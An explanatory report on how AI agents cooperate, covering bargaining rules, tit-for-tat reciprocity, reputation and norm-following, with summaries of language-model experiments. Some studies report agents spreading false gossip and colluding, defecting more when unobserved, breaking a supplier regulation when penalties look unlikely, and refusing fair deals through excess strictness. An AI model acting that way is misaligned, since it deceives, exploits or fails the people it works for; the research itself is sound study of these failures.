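The agents learned in one of two ways. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's strategy while taking into account how the change will affect what its partner learns, and has no explicit fairness rule. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent learns a joint plan that maximises a welfare function, as well as a way to punish its partner. It follows the plan until the partner departs from it, then punishes for a while. Some of these agents used the sum of payoffs as their welfare function, and others used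 the sum minus a penalty for unequal recent earnings.

The researchers compared self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it trained with, with cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run. They scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the rules being tested). A pair could therefore score 1 without choosing the rule an observer preferred.

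In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In the two games with a dispute about shares, scores fell slightly when strangers had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents also had trouble, even though they had no explicit rules. Some training runs of Bach or Stravinsky settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different runs could go to different concerts.

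In the second coin game, separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the sum and 0.95 when both cared about equality. When their rules differed, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the two players exchanged rules. Disagreement over rules probably does little harm when each agent takes less under its own rule than its partner would allow. When an agent's rule entitles it to more, the partner treats the extra coins as defection. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial rule.

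The agents in the experiment knew each other's payoffs in full, which made cooperation easier than it would be in the real world. The researchers also discarded training runs of Bach or Stravinsky in which an agent trained to maximise the sum of payoffs had learned to meet at Stravinsky instead. An agent may therefore not learn to follow the rule its developer chooses.

### The cost of flexibility

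As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues built "norm-adaptive" agents, which hold several welfare functions. Such an agent starts with one of them. If its partner's moves fit another on its list, the agent picks again at random from the list instead of punishing. It punishes only moves that fit none of them. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents had no welfare function in common. In the coin game arrangement where the score had been 0.12, making one player norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player.

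However, a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's rule. If it accepts both rules and its partner accepts only the one that favours equality, it keeps switching until it reaches that one. The flexible agent still benefits from giving way, because it gets a better outcome than if the two failed to coordinate. But a developer who expects to meet flexible agents then has a reason to build a stubborn one, and if two developers both do so, their agents face the original coordination problem again.

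Stastny and colleagues show that better design cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose it is an equilibrium for both players to follow the utilitarian rule, and also for both to follow the egalitarian rule. If the first player follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows the egalitarian one, the first player can get at most 2, which is what it would earn by adopting its partner's rule. Otherwise, every first player who met an egalitarian partner would gain by pretending to be a utilitarian. For the same reason, the second player can get at most 1.

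The two players could earn exactly 2 and 1 by taking turns on two evenings out of three and staying apart on the third. If they met on the third evening too, they would average 3 and 1.5, and the first player would have gained by being stubborn. So when an agent meets a partner with a different rule, it can avoid rewarding stubbornness only by wasting some of the gains, and an agent that never wastes any can be exploited.

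The simplest solution is for the developers to choose the same rule beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that nobody can guarantee good agreements unless developers coordinate on how their agents model a situation and choose among efficient outcomes, and it is studying ways for developers to agree on bargaining standards. A shared standard would also make incompatible commitments less likely. But the developers would first have to bargain over the standard, and each may prefer the rule that suits its own customers.

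### Which rules language models apply

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share an idea of fairness without anyone arranging it. Several models do favour total value over equality when they divide goods among other people. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate items "fairly", given how much each person valued each item. The models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the largest possible total value.

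Cookson and colleagues measured fairness by envy, which they defined more narrowly than Fehr and Schmidt did. One person envies another if they would rather have the other's items. Since some envy is often unavoidable when people cannot split items, the test allowed envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. The models averaged only 17 to 36 per cent on this test. A program that applied the Nash rule fully met the standard and still achieved 86 per cent of the largest possible total. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when the prompt presented the standard as a mathematical problem without mentioning fairness.

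The division a model chooses also depends on whether it has to produce one or select one from a list. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people can get payoffs of (80,40), which has the largest total, (45,65), which is best for the worse-off person, or (35,35), which is equal but leaves both worse off than the other options. Across a range of such problems, models rarely produced the most equal division, though people often did. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to select the fairest division from a list, they consistently preferred equality. They may value equality but have trouble finding an equal division.

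Lack of skill may also explain some of the apparent preference for efficiency. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 workers of unequal ability. It scored efficiency by tasks completed per unit of cost, and fairness from 0 to 1 by how evenly the model spread the work. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for fairness, and the paper concluded that most had a utilitarian leaning. But a simple program that favoured the most efficient workers scored 122 for efficiency, while no model reached 70. Assigning tasks at random gave a better combined score than 15 of the 20 models. The models accepted a lot of inequality for little extra output, which a skilled utilitarian allocator would not do.

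Models apply different standards when they have a stake in the result. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items and asked it to judge its share. Most models, like people, were more likely to accept divisions without envy than divisions that met only weaker standards of fairness, but they were stricter than people about the latter. Asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra said yes 30 per cent of the time. Items are often impossible to divide without envy, so an agent this strict could refuse deals that its owner would accept.

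Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard also changed with the question. The models often checked whether a share was worth at least a quarter of the total, or whether they envied another pirate, when asked if the share was acceptable, but they mostly considered their own gain when asked if they wanted to swap with someone. Two copies of the same model could therefore disagree about fairness if their owners worded the task differently.

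The swaps also separate fairness from efficiency. When a swap would leave neither side worse off, all the models took it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, whereas a substantial share of people did. Hosseini and Khanna likewise found that every model they tested divided goods differently when it was one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly. A company that chooses a negotiating agent for its fairness as a neutral judge may find that the agent applies a different standard when it represents one side.

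An agent may not follow the fairness rule it is given. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents argue over how to share intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. They gave one agent documents setting out an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or priority for the worst off, but it did not consistently produce the allocation that the framework recommended. The pair's final allocation could still meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own proposal met. The study used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both well behind current models, so newer agents may follow such instructions more closely.

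Repeated interaction with the same partner can make up for the lack of a shared rule. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), older models played repeated rounds of a version of Bach or Stravinsky, and all of them gradually coordinated better. Claude 3.5 ended close to perfect coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Agents can rely less on this kind of learning when they meet only once or when an early failure would do serious harm.

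### Comparable payoffs and honest reports

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require comparing one party's payoff with another's, which is hard for parties like the hospital and the insurer. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid this comparison because they don't depend on the units used for each party's payoffs. Under these rules, uneven Bach or Stravinsky is the same game as the even version with payoffs of (4,2) and (2,4). A coin toss is the obvious answer in the even version, so the two friends would have no dispute if neither compared payoffs.

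But a rule that ignores units also ignores how much is at stake for each side. It would select the same coin toss whether the second player's numbers stood for a mild preference or a matter of life and death. Rules that ignore units can also disagree with each other. When Bach was available on at most two evenings in three, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules gave different timetables.

Each of the four rules rewards some lie. Suppose the second player claims that Bach is worth nothing to it. Under the Nash rule, the friends then go to Stravinsky every evening, which raises the second player's true average from 1.5 to 2. The same lie raises it to 1.67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Under the utilitarian rule, the second player can get Stravinsky chosen by claiming that it is worth 4. Under the egalitarian rule, the first player gains by claiming that Stravinsky is worth 0.5, which moves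 the friends to Bach on one evening in three.

Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unwilling to disclose their agents' preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents could first agree on an explicit model of their situation and then apply a formal rule to it. This could prevent honest misunderstandings, but a party that gains by misreporting its payoffs would also gain by misreporting them in the model. This is less of a problem where outsiders can check the payoffs, as with the price of a standard good, than where the payoffs depend on private plans.

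An equal split doesn't require the parties to report their payoffs, so nobody can gain by lying about them, but it may waste value when the parties need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models with different projects negotiated over shared resources, and both asked for the same amount in 12.5 per cent of rounds. Almost half of those rounds ended in an allocation worse than the best available. The equal split may not have caused every loss, but the agents often settled for it without asking what their partner needed.

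## Reciprocity as a criterion

Under the reciprocity criterion, an agent is cooperative if it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It can do this without knowing its partner's payoffs or sharing its partner's idea of fairness. Reciprocity is direct when the agent responds to how the partner has treated the agent itself. Because the criterion depends on conduct, a reciprocating agent still counts as cooperative if its partner keeps defecting and the result is poor.

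### A rule from past conduct to the next act

A simple way to write down such a rule is to list how likely the agent is to cooperate after each possible result of the previous round. These are the percentages for the four test agents and for generous tit-for-tat, a more forgiving variant:

| Agent | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
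| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 100 | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Extortioner | 85 | 50 | 27 | 0 |
| Always-cooperator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always-defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) measures reciprocity by how far an agent's cooperation falls after a betrayal, which is the gap between the first two columns of percentages. Tit-for-tat scores 1, generous tit-for-tat 0.67, the extortioner 0.35 and the always-cooperator 0. The always-defector gets no score because it never cooperates, so nobody can betray it. The extortioner gets partial credit for retaliating, but after exploiting a cooperator it returns to cooperation about a quarter of the time, while tit-for-tat always does.

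Responsiveness alone is not enough to define a cooperative reciprocator, which also has to be willing to cooperate first. An agent that defected first and then copied its partner would have the same percentages as tit-for-tat, but two such agents would never cooperate with each other.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence for reciprocity comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the first, in which 14 programs each played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other entry, a copy of themselves and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that steady mutual cooperation would have earned. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again in a field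 of 63, although the entrants knew how it had won before.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect, which avoids needless conflict. It is retaliatory, which discourages partners from continuing to defect. It is forgiving, so cooperation can resume as soon as the partner cooperates. And it is clear, so a partner can work out that it does better by cooperating.

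Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any partner in a match. The gap between two players' scores changes only when one defects and the other cooperates, which moves it 5 points in the defector's favour. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own in the next round, so it defects as often as its partner, or once less if the partner defects in the last round. It therefore finishes level or exactly 5 points behind. In the first tournament it lost 595 to 600 to two programs, which is the score when a partner cooperates until the last two rounds and then defects in both.

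Later work has narrowed what can be concluded from tit-for-tat's tournament victories. Rapoport and colleagues split the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these contests, while another program won 30 per cent. In the original format, the ranking of the eight nice programs had depended largely on their results against two of the other programs.

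Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent, so it could have won the original tournament. The programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time, an unusually high rate, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to work well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit-for-tat finished below it. In a tournament of 272 strategies without these random errors, tit-for-tat was not among the top 16. Most of the leading strategies had been trained by computer, and they cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. *Reinforcement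 learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

An agent can be cooperative without winning tournaments. But the tournament reruns weaken the claim that owners would choose tit-for-tat for its earnings wherever they deployed it, because its success depended on meeting many similar programs and making no mistakes.

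### What retaliation achieves

Retaliation can keep defectors out of a population even when matches are short. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3*n* each in a match of *n* rounds. A lone always-defector among them earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or *n* + 4 in total. Tit-for-tat earns more when *n* is greater than 2, so it keeps out always-defectors if matches last more than two rounds on average.

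Tit-for-tat deters subtler forms of cheating only when matches are longer. A player that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5 and 0 in turn against tit-for-tat. If the probability of another round is 0.6, matches average two and a half rounds, and the alternator's expected total is 7.8, compared with 7.5 for a steady cooperator. Alternating no longer beats steady cooperation when matches average three rounds or more.

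Retaliation also limits an agent's losses against a defector. Tit-for-tat finishes 5 points behind an agent that always defects, however long the match lasts, while an agent that always cooperates falls 5 points further behind every round.

Against an extortioner, retaliation leads to lasting mutual defection. Suppose the extortioner and tit-for-tat both begin by cooperating. Sooner or later the extortioner defects, and tit-for-tat defects in the next round. If the extortioner defects again in that round, which it does 19 times in 26, both have now defected and neither will ever cooperate again. This takes about nine rounds on average. The long-run payoffs per round depend on how forgiving the partner is:

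| Partner | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperator | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat earns 0.91 less per round than it would by submitting to the extortioner, but the extortioner earns 2.73 less, which removes the profit that would lead someone to build one.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat's strictness is a weakness when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating. The first player then punishes that retaliation, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. The new mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the turn-taking again.

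If mistakes are rare and equally likely in every round, the players spend half their time taking turns defecting, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. They therefore average 2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4 = 2.25 per round, instead of the 3 they would get if both always cooperated. Two players who tossed coins to choose their moves would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average, because it lengthens the spells of cooperation and conflict in the same proportion.

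Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. If it forgives too often, though, partners can gain by defecting. Let *g* be the probability that it forgives. A partner who defects once and then cooperates first earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least 2 when *g* is 1/3 or less. A partner who always defects earns 1 + 4*g* a round on average, which is no more than 3 when *g* is 1/2 or less. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore 1/3.

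This calculation assumes that the game is almost certain to continue. If the probability of another round is δ, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 2/3. An agent can therefore safely forgive more in a long relationship than in a short one.

With a forgiveness rate of 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two generous players earn about 2.97 a round. However, a player who always defects can earn 2.33 a round from a generous player, who gets only 0.67. The defector would still earn more by cooperating.

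Tournament results support moderate forgiveness. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) traces generous tit-for-tat to Molander in 1985. It also describes a 1995 study in which Wu and Axelrod added mistakes to the second tournament at a rate of 1 per cent. Generous tit-for-tat did well, as did contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts retaliation for its accidental defections. Contrition works only if the agent knows it was at fault, and an agent that has misread a cooperative move as a defection will think its retaliation justified.

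### Reciprocity when moves have no labels

In Bach or Stravinsky, two tit-for-tat players keep giving way to each other and never meet until one of them makes a mistake. If one player insists by accident, they meet at that player's favourite concert. In the next round, that player copies its partner's concession while the partner copies its insistence, so they meet at the other concert, and they continue to take turns. This alternating pattern damages cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it is efficient and even-handed. When mistakes are rare, the players take turns half the time, so the first averages 1.5 and the second 0.75 instead of nothing.

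When a generous player forgives instead of insisting on its turn, both players give way again and keep failing to coordinate until the next mistake. A forgiveness rate that works well in one game can be harmful in another.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) defines reciprocity by effects instead of labels. The agent estimates how much each of its partner's moves raised or lowered the agent's own expected reward, compared with the partner's usual behaviour. It keeps a running balance of these effects, minus its own effects on the partner. In training, the agent gets an extra reward equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest move on the partner, so it is rewarded for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when the balance is negative.

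This method can work when nobody has decided beforehand which moves are cooperative, but it depends on a good estimate of what the partner usually does. Once the estimate matches the behaviour of a partner that always helps, further help no longer counts as a favour because it is no better than expected.

### Reputation among strangers

Agents that never meet the same partner twice cannot repay each other directly, but they can practise indirect reciprocity by helping those who have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language-model agents in a donation game. In each round, a donor could give up 1 unit so that a recipient gained 5. Donors and recipients then swapped roles and moved on to new partners.

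If everyone can see who has donated, agents can refuse to help anyone who has refused before. A donor who refuses saves 1 now but loses 5 in the next round, when it is a recipient. Donating is therefore in an agent's interest if it values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. The same reasoning works without full visibility if recipients report truthfully on their donors. It fails if agents know which round is the last, or if nobody learns how agents have treated others. Even with reports, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because donating is pointless if nobody acts on them.

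Most models followed this logic. Zhu and colleagues tested eight model set-ups, none from 2026, and told the agents to maximise their own long-run reward. Without gossip, which let recipients publish comments about donors, six of the eight never donated in the open-ended game. With gossip, donation rates rose to between 60 and 100 per cent. In a game with a known end, the four reasoning models almost never donated, even with gossip, but GPT-4o mini donated 96 per cent of the time. It responded to reputation but not to the approaching end, so an owner could expect it to keep giving after others had stopped.

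Agents can spread false gossip even without colluding. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3-235B once condemned a donor for defecting. Zhu and colleagues also introduced two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared public reports with their own experience and became less willing to help the pair. However, two liars among several honest witnesses are a fairly mild attack, and a real operator could easily create hundreds of false witnesses.

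A record of who helped is also easy to misread. Under the simplest scoring rule, an agent gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, so it damages its own reputation by refusing to help a known defector. Under more elaborate rules, the score also depends on whom the agent refused, but the agents must then agree on which refusals are justified. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written comments with a 0 or 1 and did not say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply.

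### Whether a model's cooperation is conditional

A record of cooperation does not show whether an agent would have retaliated against defection. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, and mutual defection earned each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. One group played GPT-5.2 without talking to it, a second chatted with it once before each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played other people and chatted before every round.

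People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent after a single chat and 85 per cent with repeated chat. They cooperated with other people in 76 per cent of rounds, but this gap had almost disappeared by the last three games. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating. In 99.6 per cent of the games without chat where cooperation broke down, the human had defected first.

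The evidence that GPT-5.2 cooperates conditionally is strongest in the games without chat, where nearly half of the rounds followed a defection and so showed how the model responded to one. Anwar and Georgalos compared its moves with six strategies and estimated that tit-for-tat accounted for 90 per cent of its play and unconditional cooperation for none. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, GPT-5.2 nearly always defected. Together, the results suggest that its cooperation depends on both how its partner behaves and whether they will play again, although the two experiments used different instructions.

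Talking seems to have made GPT-5.2 retaliate less strictly. In games with repeated chat, when players threatened to punish defection just after their partner had defected, they carried out the threat only half the time. The paper attributes this to the human participants, but its breakdown by speaker shows that GPT-5.2 made about 97 per cent of the threats in those games. Some of these apparent bluffs may have been offers to start again, with a warning that the next defection would be punished.

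The human results are harder to interpret. With repeated chat, an estimated 40 per cent of people used tit-for-tat against humans and an estimated zero per cent did against GPT-5.2, where unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy. But only 16 per cent of rounds in those games with GPT-5.2 followed a defection, and people who would retaliate can't be distinguished from unconditional cooperators if their partner never defects. The same problem arises when testing a model, so an observer has to defect occasionally to find out whether the model's cooperation is conditional.

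Jung and colleagues did this by pairing five small open models with extortionate and generous programs. The three reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous programs on average, while the two models without reasoning training treated both kinds almost the same. One of those two, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more after its partner had exploited it. The reasoning models retaliated against extortioners, which left both sides close to mutual defection, as happens when tit-for-tat plays an extortioner. When the prompt for one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, included a reminder that the best move in a single round might not give the best total, the difference between its cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. A model's reciprocity may therefore depend on how far ahead its prompt leads it to look.

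Reputation also affected these models, but not always in the partner's favour. When Jung and colleagues told the reasoning models that nobody would learn of their choice, the models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect reputation than against those with a slightly worse one. An agent can use a partner's good reputation as a reason to reward them or as a sign that it can safely exploit them.

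### The conditions reciprocity needs

Direct reciprocity works only when the same agents interact repeatedly. In a game played once against a stranger, tit-for-tat cooperates, so it is as exploitable as an always-cooperator. Even in a long relationship, tit-for-tat's loss is small only if all rounds matter equally. A supplier could deliver a hundred small orders and then keep the payment for a very large one without delivering it, and the buyer could not make up the loss by retaliating later. Reputation helps only if future partners hear about the theft and can identify the supplier.

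To reciprocate well, an agent also has to judge accurately what its partner did and why, because an honest disagreement can look like defection. Stastny and colleagues' agents made this mistake when they punished moves that served an impartial rule. More forgiveness reduces the harm from such misunderstandings, but a partner who knows the agent is forgiving can disguise deliberate defections as accidents.

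Finally, the parties need roughly equal power to retaliate. Suppose that cooperating costs each side 1 a round, and that a large company's cooperation is worth 5 to a small supplier, while the supplier's is worth only 1.2 to the company. If the supplier would respond to a defection by never cooperating again, a company that defects loses 1.2 in each later round but saves 1 in every round, including the current one. It has a reason to cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least 83 per cent (1/1.2). If each side's cooperation were worth 5 to the other, 20 per cent would be enough. A party that can disable the other with a single defection need not fear retaliation, even if the other would otherwise have reciprocated.

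## Norm-following as a criterion

Under the norm-following criterion, an agent is cooperative if it tends to follow the norms of the group it is dealing with. A norm is a shared rule about acceptable conduct. Because norms let bystanders agree on what counts as a wrong, bystanders who will act when they see one can protect an agent whose own retaliation would not work.

### The parts of a norm

A norm combines expected conduct, a test for breaches and a response to them. In a queue, people expect newcomers to join at the back, anyone can see who has pushed in, and the others object or refuse to make room. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats the response as the part that most needs explaining. Once people reliably punish the same acts, self-interest is enough to make others avoid them.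 Punishment in the essay's sense includes mockery, criticism and exclusion. It comes from third parties, who apply the group's test, whereas a reciprocator acts on its own sense of having been wronged.

Suppose a group playing the prisoner's dilemma expects its members to cooperate with one another and to defect against anyone who has broken this rule. The always-defector and the extortioner both break it. The always-cooperator cooperates with other members but leaves the punishing to them. Tit-for-tat punishes partners who have cheated it, but it would start by cooperating with someone who had just cheated its neighbour. Under this norm, the always-cooperator's free-riding counts against it regardless of its payoff.

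### How a norm settles Bach or Stravinsky

Suppose the two friends both see which of them reaches town first each evening, and everyone they know follows the norm that whoever arrives first chooses the venue. Both then go to that friend's favourite concert, so they meet, which neither efficiency nor private ideas of fairness could guarantee. If each arrives first half the time, one averages 3 and the other 1.5, the same as with a coin toss. They never have to compare payoffs, report them honestly or agree on what is fair.

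None of the four test agents pays attention to who arrived first, so each of them meets a norm-follower on only half the evenings:

| Agent paired with a norm-follower | Evenings on which they meet | Agent's average as first player | Agent's average as second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another norm-follower | All | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always-defector | Half | 2 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Half | 1.5 | 0.75 |
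| Always-cooperator | Half | 1 | 0.5 |

The extortioner does as well as the always-defector, because a norm-follower never retaliates and so gives it no reason to make concessions.

The norm may still be unfair. If the first player has a faster connection and always arrives first, the friends go to Bach every evening. The second player then gets 1, but would get 0 by going to Stravinsky alone. Nobody has to enforce this norm, because anyone who breaks it misses the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by breaking the norm, so how players respond to breaches matters much more.

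### Competence and compliance

An agent can break a norm because it did not notice the norm or because it noticed but did not care. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore lists the capacity to perceive norms (normative competence) separately from the tendency to follow them (compliance), and also lists willingness to punish others' breaches. It further distinguishes following a norm strategically, to avoid the consequences of breaking it, from following it without such a strategy. Both the two kinds of breach and the two kinds of compliance can be hard to tell apart from an agent's behaviour.

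Telling an agent the norm helps separate failures to learn it from failures to follow it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed AI newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and similar places where a hidden rule applied to the six to ten agents already there. The 50 rules were arbitrary, such as a required queue shape or an order for taking seats, so that a model could not recall them from its training data. A red cross marked anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer had to complete errands in new situations without breaking the rule once. Claude Opus 5 managed this 55 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44 per cent. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 91 per cent, so most of its breaches came from not knowing the rule.

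The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from watching others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but dropped the rule only when the community punished one of its own moves. An agent that learns this way has to break norms to learn them, which is tolerable in a café but not where a single breach does serious harm.

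A newcomer may also copy habits that are not part of the norm. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model could join a group's discussion of exam questions only if it followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Members answered any message that broke the rule with "No response." Even with added software for inferring norms, the newcomer tended to copy the group's meaningless habits along with the rule, and it continued to do so when the researchers penalised needless copying. Stronger models may be better at telling habits from rules. Li and colleagues added a distracting habit to eight of their scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule.

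An observer can test whether an agent complies out of fear by making a breach profitable and punishment unlikely. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, did this with twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200 for goods available elsewhere at $2,800. When the regulation was worded as a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, so that a breach would save more than it was likely to cost. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, but returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large and an audit likely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time in both the no-fine and small-fine conditions.

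An agent's compliance when no fine is mentioned is therefore weak evidence that it acts on principle, since an agent that weighs costs may assume the penalty is heavy. Consistent compliance when breaking the rule is profitable is better evidence, but it does not show that the agent will withstand other pressures. When Okamoto and colleagues worded the regulation as a plain statement of fact, kept the small fine and had an employee plead an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time.

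Another test is to remove the agents who promote a norm and see whether it survives. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents discuss and vote on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Teams of ordinary agents cooperated in 25 per cent of rounds. Teams with three members trained to argue for cooperation reached 100 per cent, and when ordinary agents replaced those three, cooperation fell only to 82.5 per cent. Nobody had punished anyone, so fear of punishment cannot explain why cooperation persisted. However, the agents could still see the previous round's outcome, so they may have been continuing a profitable pattern rather than following a norm.

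### Who punishes those who do not punish

If nobody enforces a norm, agents who follow it can be exploited, just as agents who always cooperate can. But punishing violators usually leaves the punisher worse off, so each member of a group would prefer to leave it to the others. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studies this problem in an imaginary economy of AI farmers. Half grow hops and half grow barley, and each must trade with a farmer of the other kind to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. New farms go to existing farmers in proportion to their investment. Farmers can read one another's guiding principles, or constitutions, before agreeing to trade.

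Suppose some farmers, the sharers, send half their beer to humans, while selfish farmers send none. If everyone trades with everyone, selfish farmers invest twice as much as sharers and take over. Sharers can defend themselves by refusing to trade with anyone who doesn't share, which leaves a lone selfish farmer with no partner. But a farmer who shares and trades with anybody does just as well as these enforcers, since nobody refuses to trade with it. Such farmers can spread by chance, as always-cooperators do among tit-for-tat players, and selfish farmers can then trade with them.

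Enforcers could add a second rule, to refuse anyone who trades with the selfish. But nobody would enforce this second rule, so a farmer could drop it without losing any trades. A third rule would have the same weakness. A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its original make-up whenever a few farmers with different principles appear. Chassang proves that no population that relies on a finite series of such rules can be evolutionarily stable and still send beer to humans.

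Recursive enforcement avoids the problem by having agents refuse to trade with anyone whose rules are weaker than their own, where dropping this rule also counts as weakening them. A newcomer who drops any part of the constitution can't trade with anyone who has kept all of it. If newcomers make up a share *ε* of the population, an enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − *ε* and invests half its beer, for an average of (1 − *ε*)/2. Newcomers can trade only with each other and average at most *ε*. The enforcers therefore grow faster as long as *ε* is below one third.

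The same calculation also explains how recursive enforcement can fail. The enforcers' share of the population shrinks once more than a third of farmers are selfish, whereas a selfish population can resist enforcers until two thirds of farmers are enforcers. If principles keep changing at random, a finite population will eventually cross both thresholds, but it will cross the one-third threshold far more easily. With ten farmers, one replacement at a time and very rare changes that are equally likely in either direction, Chassang's formula implies that the population would be selfish more than 99 per cent of the time.

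Chassang also simulated the economy with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. After every round the farmers revised their principles in the light of their results, and 40 farms changed hands. The last row of results comes from "pragmatic" enforcers, who share less with partners who do not share, and relax their trading rules when sharing in the population is low:

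| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

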